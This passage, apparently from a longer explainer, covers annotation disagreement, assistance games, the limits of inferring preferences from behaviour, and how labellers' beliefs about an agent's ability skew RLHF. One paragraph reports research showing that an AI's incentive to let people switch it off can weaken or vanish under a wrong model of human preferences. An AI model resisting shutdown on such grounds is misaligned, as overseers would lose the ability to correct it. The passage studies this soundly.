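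To find out which treatment suits a task, Chew and colleagues propose having labellers judge whether each other's answers make sense. If approval depends mainly on the item, the labellers are probably all trying to measure the same thing but finding some items hard. If it depends mainly on who is judging whom, they probably interpret the task differently.

Repeating questions also helps, because a person who gives the same unusual answer twice probably didn't click the wrong box. But Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a search of more than 80,000 language technology papers, which found that only 56 reported checking whether labellers answered repeated questions consistently. They also warn that disagreement can come from unclear instructions or from items that lack the necessary information. Processing the labels differently won't fix those problems,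 so engineers have to rewrite the instructions or collect better data.

### Choices as evidence of what people want

Labels can also be evidence about people's objectives. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig propose building "beneficial machines", which pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. They model this as an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

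The X-ray reader from the first section can illustrate this. For the film with the faint shadow, a follow-up scan had a loss of 1, and writing "clear" had an expected loss of 5 if a missed tumour counted as 100, or 0.75 if it counted as 15. Suppose the reader doesn't know which figure its hospital uses and at first considers both equally likely. It then sees a doctor order the scan for such a patient and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

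P(objective | choice) ∝ P(objective) × P(choice | objective).

The last factor is a model of how people err, like the radiologists' error rates in Dawid and Skene's method. Suppose doctors choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(−expected loss), so that they would order the scan 98 per cent of the time if a missed tumour counted as a loss of 100, and 44 per cent of the time if it counted as 15. Seeing the doctor order the scan then raises the probability that the loss is 100 from 0.5 to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.44) = 0.69. A system that imitated the doctor would learn only to order scans more often for films like this one, but a system that treats the doctor's choice as evidence learns about the loss from a missed tumour, which it can apply to other decisions.

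Uncertainty also gives the reader a reason to ask about the hospital's objective. Before it saw the doctor's choice, its best option was to order the scan, with a loss of 1. If it could learn the objective first, it would order the scan in one case and write "clear" in the other, for an average loss of 0.875. Asking is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.125 to the loss. In a 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used similar reasoning to show that a machine uncertain about its objective can have an incentive to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision to do so is evidence that the machine's plan is bad. The incentive is weaker if the machine's model of the person includes frequent mistakes. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that it can also disappear if the designers have given the machine a wrong model of what people might want.

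RLHF can be seen as a limited version of this approach. Its reward model treats each preference label as fallible evidence of a reply's quality, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answered at random. But the system trained on the resulting scores usually treats them as its objective and has no incentive to check with anyone whether they are right. Full assistance games are much harder to compute. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used one to train an assistant that helped people build houses in the game *Minecraft* with fewer actions, but that task is far simpler than working out what a hospital or a chatbot user wants.

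### Can behaviour separate wishes from mistakes?

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that no amount of observed behaviour can show what people want unless the observer already assumes something about how they err. Two explanations of the doctor's behaviour illustrate the problem:

- She wants to find tumours and chooses what serves her wishes.
- She wants to miss tumours and always chooses the opposite of what serves her wishes.

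In both cases she orders the scan. The usual mathematical model has the same ambiguity. It assumes that a person chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(β × *R*(*a*)), where *R* is how much the person wants the action's result and β is how reliably the person chooses what they want. Reversing the signs of both β and *R*, or doubling β and halving *R*, leaves every probability the same. This resembles the mirror image in Dawid and Skene's method, where reversing all the answers and error rates doesn't change the probability of the observed labels.

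The second explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour isn't enough to rule out absurd ones. Some of them, such as that a person wants whatever they do, are about as simple as any that fits. The true account is probably more complicated, because it has to include many wishes and many kinds of mistake.

Their result means that inferring what people want from their behaviour requires assumptions that the behaviour can't supply. People still make such inferences constantly, and they share many of the assumptions needed, for example that someone who swears after losing a game wanted to win. Designers could build these assumptions into a machine, but it would inherit any that were wrong.

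Researchers can also measure error rates in experiments. They can pay people to win a game, so that the goal is known, and record the players' mistakes. Applying those error rates elsewhere assumes that people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

Mistakes can even be informative if an observer has a good model of them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that reached this conclusion. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and always chooses correctly will pick tea every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. If the person instead errs more often when the options are close, they might pick tea 55 per cent of the time when the preference is slight and 99 per cent when it is strong, so an observer can infer the strength of the preference from how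 often they pick tea.

### Wrong assumptions about people and machines

Language models may be a poor source of assumptions about human error, even though they learn from a great deal of writing about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 problems involving choices between gambles, for which researchers had already recorded people's choices. Those choices correlated at 0.48 with the option that paid more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that option, but at only 0.61 with people's real choices. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to what people chose.

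The researchers also gave the models 47 examples of someone's choice and asked what that person preferred. GPT-4o's answers correlated 0.97 with those of human participants, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Asking people whether a model's inferences look right would therefore not expose the mistake. An assistant that made the same assumption might see a tired doctor skip a scan and conclude that she doesn't much mind missing tumours. Choosing the highest average payout is a narrow standard of rationality, since a cautious person can sensibly prefer a smaller certain sum. Even so, the models were wrong about what people would do.

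Preference labels also depend on what labellers believe about the system being trained. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a labeller who compares two drives, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, so a labeller who expects such a car will choose it. Training on that label could teach a less skilful car to take the cliff road and fall off.

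Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car arrives and −1 if it falls, and the inland road is worth 0. A labeller who thinks the car will arrive 90 per cent of the time values the cliff road at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained car arrives only 40 per cent of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the inland road is better. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, if the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ at 0.9, this limit is ten times δ.

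In one experiment, researchers changed human labellers' preferences by changing what the labellers believed the agent could do. In simulations, labels based on the assumption that the agent had perfect ability were often worse for training than labels based on a more realistic view. Standard RLHF reward modelling would treat the choice of the cliff road as a fact about which drive is better. An engineer could avoid this by telling labellers how well the car is likely to drive, or by asking them what they assumed.
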